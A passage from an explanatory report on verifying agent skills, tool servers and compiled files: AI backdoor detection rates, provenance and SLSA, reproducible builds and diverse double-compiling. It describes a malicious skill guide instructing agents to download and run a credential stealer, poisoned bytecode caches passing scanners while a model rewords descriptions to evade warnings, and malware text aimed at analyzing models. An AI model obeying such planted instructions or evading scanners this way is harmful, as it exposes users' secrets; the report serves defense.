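A reconstruction gives a reviewer much more than a summary does, because the reviewer can read it, compile it and compare it with the original. But 92.8% similarity is no evidence of safety. Seven functions in the original had no match. Even a matched function can differ by a few lines, and the dnsmasq backdoor needed only seven lines in an existing function.

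### Finding something and finding nothing

To certify that a program contains no backdoor, an agent has to account for everything the program can do, whereas finding one backdoor is enough to show that it contains one. The programs in BinaryAudit often had hundreds or thousands of functions, and a model that correctly explained all but one could still have missed the backdoor.

Some of what a program can do may not be readable in its file. *Beating XLoader at Speed* (Bukhteyev, 2025) describes malware that decrypts its code only while running and hides its real control servers among dozens of fakes. AI saved the analysts days of manual work, but they already knew the program was malware. Someone who receives an unfamiliar file does not know whether an encrypted block is worth that effort. Kaye mentions PROMPTSTEAL, malware that uses AI to change its behavior while running, so even a complete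 account of the file might not cover everything the program later does.

As with skills, certifying compiled code also requires judging its purpose, since the same upload can be theft or backup. And a file can contain text aimed at the model that analyzes it. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) cites reports of real malware that does this.

### What an alarm or a clean report is worth

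On Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the results page for BinaryAudit, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a 49% detection rate and a 17% false positive rate. Suppose that one compiled file in 10,000 is malicious, which is an assumption for the sake of the example. The formula used earlier for skill scanners then gives the chance that an alarm is right:

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.49 \times 0.0001}{0.49 \times 0.0001 + 0.17 \times 0.9999} \approx \frac{1}{3{,}500}$$

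Among a million files, 100 would be malicious, and the model would catch 49 of them while raising nearly 170,000 false alarms. The model may flag more than 49% of malicious files, because in most tasks an agent that suspected the wrong function got no credit. But even if it flagged every malicious file, only about one alarm in 1,700 would be right.

For vouching, the chance that a file is malicious after the model has found nothing matters more:

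$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{no alarm}) = \frac{0.51 \times 0.0001}{0.51 \times 0.0001 + 0.83 \times 0.9999} \approx \frac{1}{16{,}300}$$

The risk was one in 10,000 before the model looked at the file, and the clean report reduced it by somewhat less than half. Most of the reassurance comes from the assumption that malicious files are rare. Newer models would probably do much better, given the gains on SRE-Bench, but a better guarantee requires measuring how often they miss hidden backdoors. A model that missed only 1% of them and raised no false alarms would reduce the risk to about one in a million.

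Quesma also lists GPT-5.2 Codex, at its highest effort setting, with 46% detection and no false alarms at all. That looks like the answer to the first calculation, but the whole benchmark has only 33 tasks, and only some of them use clean files. If a model has a true false positive rate of $f$, the chance that it raises no alarm on $n$ clean files is $(1-f)^n$. The largest rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, at the usual 95% level, is therefore

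$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Even if all 33 tasks had used clean files, the actual false-alarm rate could be almost 9%, and then only about one alarm in 1,900 would be right. Rerunning the same few files would not help much, because it would not show how the model treats other programs.

Grabowski and colleagues say that practical malware detection needs a false positive rate below 0.001%. At that rate, if a model detected 49% of malicious files and one file in 10,000 was malicious, about five in six alarms would be correct. Showing that a model meets this standard would require testing it on about 300,000 clean files without a single false alarm.

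Where malicious files are common, a larger share of a model's alarms are correct. Quintero, Bennett and Tarter (2025), in *Reversing at Scale*, ran an AI analyzer on all 9,981 new Apple programs that reached VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, on 18 October 2025. It found several pieces of malware that no antivirus product had detected, and it helped correct 30 false alarms by antivirus products. People send files to VirusTotal partly because they find them suspicious, so malicious files are presumably much more common there than in an ordinary software collection. These results make a good case for using a model to decide which files to examine first, but they do not include the number of malicious files that the analyzer missed.

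### Checking the model's report

A person who cannot read the whole program may still be able to check one claim about it. This is easiest if the model has to give the address of the code behind each finding, as in BinaryAudit. The reviewer can then open that function in a decompiler and see whether the instruction is there and where its input comes from. That would have exposed both mistakes described earlier, because the flaw Gemini 3 Pro reported was not in the code and the command in dnsmasq came from a network message. Some commercial tools now support this, including Binary Ninja's paid AI assistant, which links its results to evidence in the code and shows how much of a program the agents have covered.

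A test can be better than a second reading. To check a model's report that lighttpd runs commands from a certain line of a web request, someone can send such a request to an isolated copy and see whether the output comes back. The result does not depend on how convincing the report is, and a colleague can repeat the test. SRE-Bench grades its agents with tests like this. For example, a decoder passes if it restores the files exactly. But the benchmark's graders were private, and a user has to devise the test. Astra was right at least once in four attempts on 99.2% of the files, but on 69 of the 262 files some attempts were right and others wrong. A user with conflicting reports would have to find out which to believe.

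If the test is code that the model wrote, it needs to be checked before anyone runs it. Researchers at Gen Digital had a model translate part of a malicious program into Python. Before running the translation, they automatically checked that it used only operations from a short permitted list, in case the model had made a mistake or the malware had influenced the model.

Agreement between tools can mislead. A text search, a decompiler and a summary may all show the same suspicious phrase because all three took it from one place in the file. A phrase such as "credential dump enabled" also does not show that the program steals credentials. Santos-Grueiro used reports that combined the output of three analysis tools to test two rules for accepting claims. The first rule counted each tool's output as separate evidence and accepted all 32 false claims. The second grouped outputs by their origin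 in the file and accepted all 32 true claims and none of the false ones. A reviewer can apply the second rule by asking how many different places in the program support a finding.

These checks work when the model reports a problem, but a clean report gives the reviewer no address to open and no attack to try. The most useful substitute is probably an inventory of every place where the program runs a command, opens a connection or reads a secret, with the source of the data in each case. It should also list the parts of the program that the model did not examine. A reviewer can then check some of the entries. BinaryAudit's tasks and methods are public, so a team can also measure its own miss rate by planting harmless backdoors in similar programs and mixing them in with the real work. Kaye's team has a person review every conclusion before it goes out.

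The compiled copy of `utils.py` should be one of the easier cases, because Python bytecode keeps many names from the source code. If a model reports that the copy collects environment variables and points to the instructions that do it, a reviewer can open the source script and quickly see that it has no such code. If the model finds nothing suspicious, the reviewer has learned a little about the file but still has to find out who made it and from what.

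## What do signatures and provenance records prove?

A colleague who receives the formatting skill can check whether its files are the ones the author released without reading any bytecode. Comparing hashes answers this almost completely. The colleague can also check the files' provenance, meaning evidence of who made them, from what source and by what process, without reading bytecode. Signatures and signed records help with this, but they can be valid for a malicious file.

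### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, called its hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, gives a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Two files could in principle share a hash, but no publicly known method can find such a pair for SHA-256. If two people get the same hash, they can therefore assume they have the same file, even if neither can read it.

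A hash does not show who made the file. To show that, the maker signs the file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone who could use the private key signed this exact file.

An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, for example that a particular build service compiled it. The open project in-toto provides a standard format for such statements. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, each one lists the artifacts it applies to, the type of claim, and the claim itself. Software matches the statement to a file only by hash, so renaming the file makes no difference. The claim can be about almost any part of producing the software, including a build, a vulnerability scan or a code review.

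Signers once had to keep a private key safe for years. Sigstore, another open project, ties each signature to an account instead. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the Cosign program creates a new key pair in memory. The Fulcio service checks that the signer is logged in to an account and issues a short-lived certificate linking the public key to that account. Cosign signs the file, then stores the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public log. A verifier needs to know only which account should have signed the file.

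Someone who steals access to a signer's account can sign as its owner. The *Security Model* for Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, assumes that a valid login token is enough to prove ownership of an email address. Owners can find signatures they did not make in Sigstore's logs, but only if they check. Sigstore's *Threat Model* therefore calls monitoring critical and recommends two-factor login.

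Signatures are also reliable only if nobody can break the cryptography behind them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, so the effect on the signatures described here is unknown. The findings do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes work that lets Sigstore change algorithms, but the Sigstore project expects that programs using Sigstore will need changes to move to post-quantum cryptography.

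### Checking one package

Suppose the author of the formatting skill publishes it as a single archive, `formatter.zip`. A hosted build service made the archive from a public repository and signed this record (the values are invented):

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Artifact | `formatter.zip`, SHA-256 hash beginning 9f2c |
| Type of claim | Build provenance |
| Builder | The hosted build service |
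| Source repository | `example-team/formatter` |
| Source revision | Commit beginning 4be1 |
| Parameters | Release build |

A commit is a saved state of the repository, so the revision tells a reviewer exactly which files to read. A verifier, usually a program, goes through five steps:

1. Compute the hash of the downloaded archive and compare it with the hash in the record. If they differ, the record is about some other file.
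2. Check the signature on the record. With Sigstore, this includes checking the certificate and the log entry.
3. Check who signed. Anyone with an account can produce a valid signature, so the verifier needs a list of the signers it trusts, in this case build services.
4. Read the source repository, the revision and the builder from the record.
5. Compare these and the build parameters with a policy. This one might accept only release builds that the expected service made from `example-team/formatter`.

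In symbols, the verifier applies the rule

$$\text{ACCEPT} \iff H(a) = d \;\wedge\; \text{Valid}(\sigma, k) \;\wedge\; k \in T \;\wedge\; (b, r, p) \in P$$

Here $a$ is the archive, $H(a)$ is its hash, and $d$ is the hash in the record. The signature $\sigma$ was made by identity $k$, and $T$ is the set of trusted signers. The builder is $b$, the source is $r$, the parameters are $p$, and $P$ is the set of combinations of these three that the policy allows. The rule uses the archive's contents only to compute the hash, so the verdict does not depend on whether the skill tidies text or steals passwords.

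The policy is the easiest part to get wrong, because someone has to know the right repository. SLSA's *Build* guidance on verification describes three ways to set expectations. A verifier can accept the first version it sees and raise an alert if later records differ. The producer can state what to expect. The package's name can also determine the source, as in Go, where the name is the repository's location.

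The verifying program can have flaws too, so it needs security updates like any other program. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Sigstore/Cosign/V3 package* describes a 2026 flaw that, under certain conditions, made Cosign accept a log entry that did not refer to the artifact.

### What the SLSA levels add

A build record is only as good as the system that wrote it. SLSA, pronounced "salsa" and short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a specification that grades such systems. The current version is 1.2, and SLSA's *Build* track has four levels:

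| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | A record of how the build ran, which may be unsigned | Honest mistakes, though the record is trivial to forge |
| L2 | A hosted build service that generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | A hardened service that keeps builds apart and keeps its signing secrets away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

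The difference between L2 and L3 mattered on 11 May 2026, when attackers compromised TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers published 84 malicious versions in six minutes on npm, the main JavaScript package registry. These versions had valid provenance records that named the correct repository, release procedure and branch.

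The records were also accurate. TanStack's real release procedure had run, but the attackers had already planted code in a cache it shared with other jobs. That code took the procedure's login token from memory and used it to publish and sign the packages.

Several news reports said that the packages had L3 attestations. SLSA (2026) replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2, and that a service meeting L3 would have prevented the cache tampering. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but its argument is sound because L3 explicitly forbids one build from planting false entries in a cache that another build uses.

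SLSA also concedes that a policy check for the expected builder would have passed these packages. The one visible oddity was that both build runs published packages despite ending in failure. An alert for that could have caught the attack within minutes, though a more careful attacker would not have triggered it. On 28 August, Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* reported another malicious npm release with valid provenance.

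L2 is still worth having because it stops an impostor without access to the official repository from producing a record that names that repository. Projects on GitHub can reach L3 by building with a shared workflow instead of writing their own, but they then have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

### What a valid record leaves open

A valid record does not show that the source is benign. SLSA says it does not address organizations that produce malicious software on purpose. Even a perfect L3 service will compile a malicious program and sign an accurate record of the build.

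It also doesn't show that anyone read the source. Version 1.2 of SLSA added a Source Track, which covers how each commit came about. Its records can include whether the repository enforced its review rules and which accounts took part. These records help catch someone who changes the code alone, but they have the same limit as a GitHub approval, which shows that an account agreed, not what its owner looked at. If the author of the formatting skill had committed a compiled copy that didn't match its source, and a colleague had approved it without looking, the build service would have packed it into `formatter.zip` and every check would have passed.

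A valid signature also doesn't prove that the signer is honest. The signatures on the backdoored xz releases were genuine because the attacker was a maintainer who was authorized to make releases. TanStack's maintainers were honest, but attackers used their project's identity. In both cases, a verifier finds a valid signature from an expected signer, as it would for a harmless release.

### Where these records exist

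Package registries support signatures and provenance much better than skill marketplaces do. npm supports L2 provenance, and PyPI, the main registry for Python, supports attestations based on Sigstore. The common skill format requires only a SKILL.md file, so a skill can be complete without a signature. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attack through the marketplace skills.sh and mentions no signature check there.

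Tool servers, programs that offer an agent tools such as a calendar or a database search, are not much better off. Most use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article in The Hacker News by the security company Ox Security, said in October that MCP marketplaces still lacked vetting, code signing and verification of origin. A server distributed as an npm or PyPI package can carry that registry's records, but the user's software has to check them.

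A team can require signatures without waiting for the marketplaces. Cosign can sign any file, so a curator can approve `formatter.zip`, sign it, and set the team's computers to reject any skill without the curator's signature.

### Pinning, and the clones on skills.sh

The simplest use of a hash is pinning. The reviewer records the hash of the approved version, and the agent's software loads only a version with the same hash. The hash has to cover the whole folder, including images, scripts and compiled files. A version number or a branch name is a weaker pin, because a publisher may be able to attach the same label to different files.

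The attack that Zenity found began with files that deserved approval. On 2 July 2026, someone using the name Karli copied the source of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a look-alike repository. By 5 July, the skills.sh marketplace was listing the copied skills, still unchanged and harmless. On 11 July, Karli added a malicious setup guide in seven places. The guide told agents to download a program from Karli's server and run it. The program searched for passwords and access keys. That day, the skills ranked eighth on the marketplace's trending list.

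They stayed up until 2 August, when skills.sh and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. By then the marketplace's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs. That figure comes from research by Zenity, a security vendor, and adds up the counters for several skills that refer to one another. Zenity stresses that the total is not a count of separate users and that the number of victims is unknown.

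Anyone who approved the skills on 5 July and pinned their hashes would have kept the harmless files, but accepting later updates automatically would have brought in the setup guide. Checking provenance would probably not have helped on 11 July, because the harmful update came from the same repository as the harmless version. A verifier that accepts the first version and compares later ones with it would have found the same publisher and a new commit, as with any update. A policy that allowed only Paperclip's real repository would have rejected the clone from the start.

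A fresh review of the update had a good chance of catching the problem. The seven new files were identical, so a reviewer had to read only one, and it openly told the agent to download and run a program. Reviewing an update is usually much faster than reviewing a whole skill because the reviewer can start with the changes, but the reviewer must also consider how they affect the rest of the skill. In this case, the main skill files described legitimate tasks and sent the agent to the setup guide only when Paperclip was not available.

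Pinning would have protected only the early users. One skill had 2,264 installs on 5 July, and some approached 300,000 by the end, so most users probably installed the skills after the files had turned malicious and would have pinned the malicious version. For them, the harmless week mattered mainly because it gave the skills time to gain users, and their only protection was to review a skill before installing it.

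A pin also fixes only the files it covers. The setup guide fetched its program from a web address, and Karli could change what that address returned without changing the skill. Unit 42 found the same approach in other malicious skills, which sent Mac users through text-sharing sites whose contents the attackers could update. A reviewer should therefore either treat a download inside a skill as a separate artifact that needs its own hash or refuse it.

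The same campaign included a Python package, paperclip-ai, that shows how accurate provenance can point a reviewer to the wrong code. Its public repository contained harmless-looking source, but the release workflow instead downloaded files that Karli had uploaded by hand and published them on PyPI. A provenance record could have accurately named the repository, the commit and the workflow, and a reviewer who read only the program's source would have found nothing wrong. The workflow was also in the repository, so a reviewer who follows a record back to its source should read the build instructions too. Other researchers identified the package as malicious within an hour of its release, while the skills stayed up for three weeks.

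A pinned skill does not receive security fixes until somebody reviews them, and removing a skill from the marketplace does not delete installed copies. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users had to delete the Paperclip clones themselves. A team that pins skills should keep a list of where each one is installed.

### Tool servers with nothing to pin

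Pinning requires a file, and an MCP server that runs on the user's own machine has one, but many users do not pin it. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) explains that skills are usually static files that people update by hand, while a server set to "latest" fetches new code every time the agent loads it. Users can prevent this by specifying an exact version and hash.

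A remote server runs on somebody else's machine. The agent sends it a request and receives an answer, and the program never reaches the user. The publisher may link to a public repository, but the server can run different code, and even a careful review of the repository would not reveal this.

Ox Security's figures suggest that this is common. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company examined 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. It found that 67% of MCP servers ran on publisher-controlled infrastructure, so nobody else could verify the deployed code. It could identify a source owner for 70% of the servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. These counts also come from a vendor that sells products for this problem.

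Ox also reports that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed. This is presumably 82% of the malicious servers, since the figure would be implausibly high for all servers. If so, watching for changes would have caught only the remaining 18%, because the others had no harmless version to compare with a later one.

The agent's software can still hash the tool descriptions that a server supplies, because these are text that the model reads, and ask for a new review when they change. It can also confirm that it has reached the right web address. Neither check covers the server's code or its future answers.

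Even a server's operator can change. Ox's October study of 15,465 listed servers found that 2.3% of their 5,095 web hostnames no longer worked. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year, and the new owner would receive requests from every agent whose settings still listed the old server.

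## Can a compiled file be tied to source that people have read?

With a provenance record, a reviewer has to trust the build service's statement of which source it compiled. A reviewer who has both the source and the compiled file can instead compile the source again and compare the results. This takes about two milliseconds for the compiled copy of `utils.py`. It is much harder for an operating system, because two builds of the same source often differ even when no one has tampered with either. Debian's volunteers have worked on this problem for more than a decade.

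### Why Python keeps compiled copies

The first time a program imports `utils.py`, Python usually saves the bytecode in a folder named `__pycache__`, and later runs load this cached copy. If someone edits `utils.py`, the cached copy goes out of date, so Python needs a quick way to detect the change.

Each cache therefore begins with a 16-byte header. Peterson (2017), in *PEP 552*, a design proposal for Python 3.7, set out the current layout:

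| Part of the file | Timestamp cache (the default) | Hash cache |
|---|---|---|
| First 4 bytes | Version of the bytecode format | The same |
| Next 4 bytes | Zero | Flags, including whether Python should check the hash |
| Next 8 bytes | The script's modification time and size | A hash of the script |
| The rest | The bytecode | The bytecode |

For a timestamp cache, Python compares the time and size in the header with those of the script. For a checked hash cache, it hashes the script and compares the result with the hash in the header. For an unchecked hash cache, it compares nothing and relies on something else, such as a Linux package manager, to keep the cache current.

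Every field in the header describes either the script or the version of Python, not the bytecode that follows, so a correct header can precede bytecode that came from a different program. The publisher of a skill supplies the script, the header and the bytecode, so a header that matches the script is no evidence that the bytecode does.

Peterson wrote that the security of the hash was not a concern, which is reasonable for a check that only has to catch stale files. Python has an option that makes it check every hash-based cache, but the option doesn't affect timestamp-based caches. Even a correct hash of the script doesn't show that the bytecode was compiled from that script.

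Publishers rarely need to ship bytecode caches. In *Beyond Source*, Chen, Xie and Li (2026) collected 1,034,843 package files from PyPI and found bytecode in 7,388 (0.7%) of them. Under packaging guidance, wheels, the ready-to-install archives most Python users download, should not contain caches.

### Seven scanners and 100 mismatched skills

Ohm, Pohl and colleagues (2026) had already studied poisoned caches in ordinary Python packages. In October 2026, Liao and colleagues tested whether skill scanners could detect a poisoned cache. To each of 100 clean skills, they added a Python module with harmless source code but a cache that behaved differently. A language model then reworded the skill's description in response to each scanner's warnings, producing up to five versions without changing the cache. They ran everything in isolated containers with dummy secrets.

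Auditor, SlowMist and Vetter accepted all 100 skills, SkillFortify accepted 96, Cisco and HSS accepted 95 each, and ExecScan accepted 94. Liao and colleagues counted a scanner as recognizing the hidden behavior only if a finding identified the substituted cache, what it did, or the file that carried it. No finding did. The few rejections were based on the wording or the mere presence of a cache. ExecScan does not examine the `__pycache__` folder.

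A package that passes a scanner may still fail to carry out its hidden behavior, so the researchers also ran the skills in Claude Code with the model MiniMax-M3, using four of the scanners as gates. Depending on the scanner, 76 to 83 of the 100 skills passed and then carried out the hidden behavior.

These numbers measure how scanners treat a mismatched package and are little evidence of how many existing skills an attacker could convert this easily. Only 13 of the 100 skills already had a script that could lead to the module, so the researchers had to add a step to the other 87. They also did not show that the altered skills still did their original jobs well.

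### Following a task to the file that runs

The defense that Liao and colleagues propose, execution-aware validation (EAV), starts from what the computer would run instead of from the files that are easiest to read. It has four stages:

1. EAV draws an execution graph, a map of how one part of the skill leads to another. In the formatting skill, an instruction in SKILL.md leads to `utils.py`, which leads to the cache. The graph also follows data that one file writes and another reads.
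2. It labels each part with its effects, such as reading a file, contacting a server or running a command. Fixed rules find most of these. A language model may propose others, but EAV gives a proposal full weight only if it comes with an exact quotation from a real line and meets several further conditions.
3. It applies three tests. One asks whether sensitive data can travel along the graph to a point where it leaves the machine. Another looks for forbidden sequences of effects. The third, provenance closure, requires that EAV has either validated every file the task can reach or derived it from something validated.
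4. It considers the skill's stated purpose. A good reason can excuse a suspicious-looking upload, but it cannot excuse a failure of provenance closure.

For a cache, the third test comes down to this rule:

$$a \in V_{\text{trusted}} \iff \exists\, s \in C_{\text{src}}:\; \text{pair}_\rho(a,s) \;\wedge\; \nu(a) = \nu(\text{Compile}_\rho(s))$$

Here $a$ is the cache, $V_{\text{trusted}}$ is the set of trusted files, and $C_{\text{src}}$ is the source that EAV has inspected. $\text{pair}_\rho(a,s)$ means that Python, configured as $\rho$, would load $a$ in place of the script $s$. $\text{Compile}_\rho(s)$ is the file produced by freshly compiling $s$ with the matching version of Python. The function $\nu$ (nu) removes differences that don't matter before the comparison. This process of compiling and comparing is called trusted reproduction.

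How well the check works depends on $\nu$. If $\nu$ removed nothing, a cache compiled from the correct source could fail just because its author used a different folder. EAV therefore ignores file names and line numbers. It keeps the instructions, the names of variables and functions, the exception tables, and every constant with its type, and it does the same for nested functions. A cache that differs from the source only in one web address fails, even though its instructions have the same structure.

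The two sides are equal for a faithful cache of `utils.py`. The cache in the Trail of Bits skill would fail this comparison because code that collects environment variables needs names and instructions that the visible script never uses.

Recovering source from bytecode is less reliable. Chen, Xie and Li found that at least one decompiler produced source for 204,901 of 204,904 compiled files made for recent versions of Python, but they did not verify that this source behaved like the bytecode. They also altered bytecode at random and found 1,009 distinct ways to make the interpreter fail. None recurred when they decompiled the altered bytecode and ran the resulting source. Bytecode can put Python into states that normal compilation does not produce, so decompiled source may not show everything the file can do. Trusted reproduction avoids this problem because it does not require anyone to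 work out what the supplied bytecode does.

### Five ways to check a cache

Liao and colleagues compared five checks on 100 substituted caches and 100 harmless ones. Fourteen of the harmless caches had no source beside them.

| Check | Substitutions caught | Harmless caches flagged | No verdict | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject every package with a cache | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0.2 ms |
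| Header consistency | 0 of 100 | 14 of 100 | 0 | 0.3 ms |
| Analysis of the bytecode alone | 100 of 100 | 17 of 100 | 0 | 1.4 ms |
| Trusted reproduction | 100 of 100 | 0 of 86 | 14 | 2.2 ms |
| Complete EAV | 100 of 100 | 0 of 86, plus the 14 without source | 0 | 39.8 ms |

Header consistency does worst because whoever substitutes a cache can also give it a valid header. Trusted reproduction made no mistakes on the files it could check, but with only 86 harmless pairs, its actual false positive rate could still be about 4%. It could not check the 14 caches without source. The complete system, EAV, rejects such caches, so it rejected 14% of the harmless ones.

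The crudest rule also caught everything, and its false alarms matter less than they appear to in the table, because if the source is present, a marketplace can delete the cache and accept the rest of the package. Liao and colleagues tried a version of this repair on 99 packages that contained code. They rebuilt the caches from the inspected source, which removed the substituted bytecode from all of them.

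Trusted reproduction is still worth running, because a cache that doesn't match its source is a strong reason to investigate the publisher, whereas the presence of a cache usually means only that someone forgot to delete it. Rewording a description cannot affect the check, which also adds almost no time, since a complete EAV scan took a median of 15.6 seconds per skill on a mixed set.

### Reproducible builds

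The same idea applies to any compiled program. A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source gets the same file, byte for byte. Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, write this as

$$\text{src}_1 = \text{src}_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{build}_1(\text{src}_1) = \text{build}_2(\text{src}_2)$$

where $\text{build}_1$ might be the publisher's build and $\text{build}_2$ an independent one on another machine. If the publisher's machine secretly adds a back door, the second build will lack it and the hashes will differ. To avoid that, an attacker would have to corrupt both builds in the same way.

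Harmless differences get in the way of this comparison:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the build | A manual page that includes its build date | Use a fixed date from the source |
| Order of files | Two disks that list the same folder differently | Sort the files before packing them |
| Location | A program that stores the path of the folder where someone compiled it | Build in a standard folder, or remove the path |
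| Local settings | A font file that varies with the time zone | Fix the time zone and language |
| Tool versions | A newer compiler that arranges the code differently | Record the exact versions and use them again |

Python's caches used to be on this list. Two people who compiled the same script could get different caches if their copies had different modification times. Peterson proposed hash caches to solve this problem, not to stop attackers.

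Developers have tools for finding such differences. According to Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes these methods, disorderfs is a file system designed to behave unpredictably to expose hidden dependence on file order. The project's diffoscope tool unpacks two builds and locates the differences between them.

Gevers announced in *bits from the release team* (May 2026) that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian prepares its next release in a collection of packages called testing. The software that moves packages into testing now blocks new packages that Debian cannot reproduce and updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. In a follow-up message, Gevers allowed exceptions, but maintainers must ask for them and explain why they can't fix the problem.

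Two tests measure how reproducible Debian's packages are. Reproducible Builds runs a stress test that builds each package under varied conditions, and 95.4% of the packages for Debian's next release came out identical. The other test recreates the conditions of the original build, which Debian records in a file, and checks whether the result matches the package that users download. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported a match rate above 98% for every type of processor. Gevers considers the second test the one that matters to users, because it checks the files they run.

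Even 98% leaves a gap for a user who wants a fully verified system. If each of 100 packages had an independent 98% chance of being reproducible, the chance that all of them were would be

$$0.98^{100} \approx 13\%$$

The real figure may be much higher, because the packages that every system needs are probably reproducible more often than average, and failures are unlikely to be independent. In June 2026 Reproducible Builds described a demonstration in which a package installs only if it and all its dependencies are reproducible.

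Elsewhere the rates vary enormously. F-Droid, which distributes open-source Android apps, had confirmed 18,904 app versions as reproducible when it published them. Researchers whose work Reproducible Builds summarizes later managed to rebuild 83% of these, and 94% of the rebuilt apps were identical, or about 78% of the total. Most failures came from components that were no longer available. A package can therefore become impossible to check although nobody has touched it. At the other extreme, a study in the February report from Reproducible Builds found that only 2.7% of the Docker images that could be built at all were reproducible by default. (Docker images package a program with the system files it needs.)

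### Rebuilding other people's packages

A package can be rebuilt without its publisher's help. Suozzo (2025), in *Introducing OSS Rebuild*, describes a Google service that does this for packages from PyPI, npm and crates.io, the registry for Rust. It works out a likely build recipe from the package's published information, runs the build in a minimal, monitored environment, and compares the result with the published package after removing differences such as archive compression. If they match, Google publishes a signed attestation with the recipe, so others can repeat the build. OSS Rebuild does not issue an attestation for a package that contains code missing from its public repository. Google currently covers only the most popular packages in each registry.

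To measure how well this approach works on PyPI, Dietrich and White tried to rebuild 10,449 releases of popular packages with OSS Rebuild and with Macaron, a similar tool from Oracle. The attempts took about 24 days on one computer.

| Result | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Releases attempted | 10,449 | 10,449 |
| Rebuild succeeded | 7,106 | 5,908 |
| Source also matched the published package | 5,960 | 5,541 |
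| Equivalent to the published package | 3,588 | 4,374 |
| Identical to the published package | 1,092 | 1,131 |

Only about 11% of the attempted releases came out identical. A team that treated all the rest as suspicious would get so many alerts that it would soon stop reading them.

Most of the variation that Dietrich and White found came from metadata. For example, a wheel records which tool built it and lists hashes of its own files, so a trivial change to one file also changes that list. Their program, daleq4py, uses explicit rules to remove such differences and compares what is left, much as $\nu$ does for caches. It ignores comments and line endings in source files, as well as the name of the build tool if that tool is on a trusted list. With these rules, about 42% of the releases attempted with OSS Rebuild counted as equivalent.

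A rule that ignores too much could hide an attack. Dietrich and White reviewed their rules carefully, and the program records which rules it applied, but they have no machine-checked proof that the rules never discard anything important.

The study's more serious limitation is that it left out 1,731 releases with compiled components, because neither tool builds them. The 42% therefore comes from packages whose code people can mostly read anyway, and the study provides no rate for compiled components, where reviewers most need help.

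### Finding the right source

A rebuild is meaningful only if it starts from the right source. For version 1.5.2 of the freezegun package, Macaron followed the provenance record to the commit that started the release. The project updated its version number in a later commit, so the rebuild produced version 1.5.1. Macaron's developers have since fixed this. The record correctly identified what triggered the release, but the code it pointed to differed slightly from the code in the package.

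*VCAligner* (2026), another paper in the July report from Reproducible Builds, addresses this by matching a released package's contents against the project's whole history instead of trusting its version labels. The labels were enough for 85% of 2,984 PyPI packages. For the remaining 15%, reviewers who relied on the labels would have had to search more than 10.3 million commits. Matching by content reduced this to under 65,000.

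Debian's test rebuilds a package from Debian's own source package. For the backdoored xz, that source came from the release package and included the altered build file, so an independent rebuild would probably have produced the same backdoored library and passed the test. Comparing the release package with the public repository could have revealed the altered file. According to a report reposted on longform.social, Lucas Nussbaum has since announced Debaudit, a service that checks whether Debian's source packages are themselves faithful.

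### What if the compiler is corrupt?

Everything so far assumes that the compiler is not corrupt. If two people rebuild a program with the same corrupt compiler, they will get identical files, and both files will contain whatever the compiler added. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture explains how a compiler can be corrupt even if its own source is clean.

Thompson began with a harmless example. C programmers write `\v` for a character called the vertical tab, and the compiler has to turn this into the number 11. The first time, someone has to write 11 in the compiler's source. Once that source has been compiled, the programmer can replace 11 with `\v`, and the existing compiler will fill in the right value. The number then no longer appears in the source, but each compiler still puts it into the next compiler it builds.

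Thompson's compiler also passes on the login back door whenever it compiles a new compiler, even from clean source, so recompiling the compiler or the login program does not remove it.

David A. Wheeler developed the best-known reply, diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and in his 2009 dissertation *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. It uses a second compiler to test the first. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler, $s$ its source and $T$ a different compiler for the same language. $X(s)$ means the file that compiler $X$ produces from $s$. In the simplest case, where $A$ is supposed to have compiled itself, the procedure is:

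1. Compile $s$ with $A$ and confirm that the result is $A$ again. This establishes that the build is repeatable.
2. Compile $s$ with $T$. Call the result $B_1 = T(s)$.
3. Compile $s$ with $B_1$. Call the result $B_2 = B_1(s)$.
4. Check whether $B_2 = A$, byte for byte.

$B_1$ will differ from $A$, because two compilers translate the same source into different machine code. But if $A$ is a faithful translation of $s$, as $B_1$ is, the two should behave the same way and produce the same output when given $s$ as input. If $A$ contains Thompson's addition, $B_2$ will lack it and so differ from $A$, because nothing in $s$ or $T$ could have supplied it.

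The argument assumes that the compiler $s$ describes is deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input and settings. It also assumes that $T$ compiles $s$ correctly and does not carry the same attack. $T$ need not be trustworthy in general, so a slow old compiler with other faults will do. The computer that runs the test and the program that compares the files also must not be compromised.

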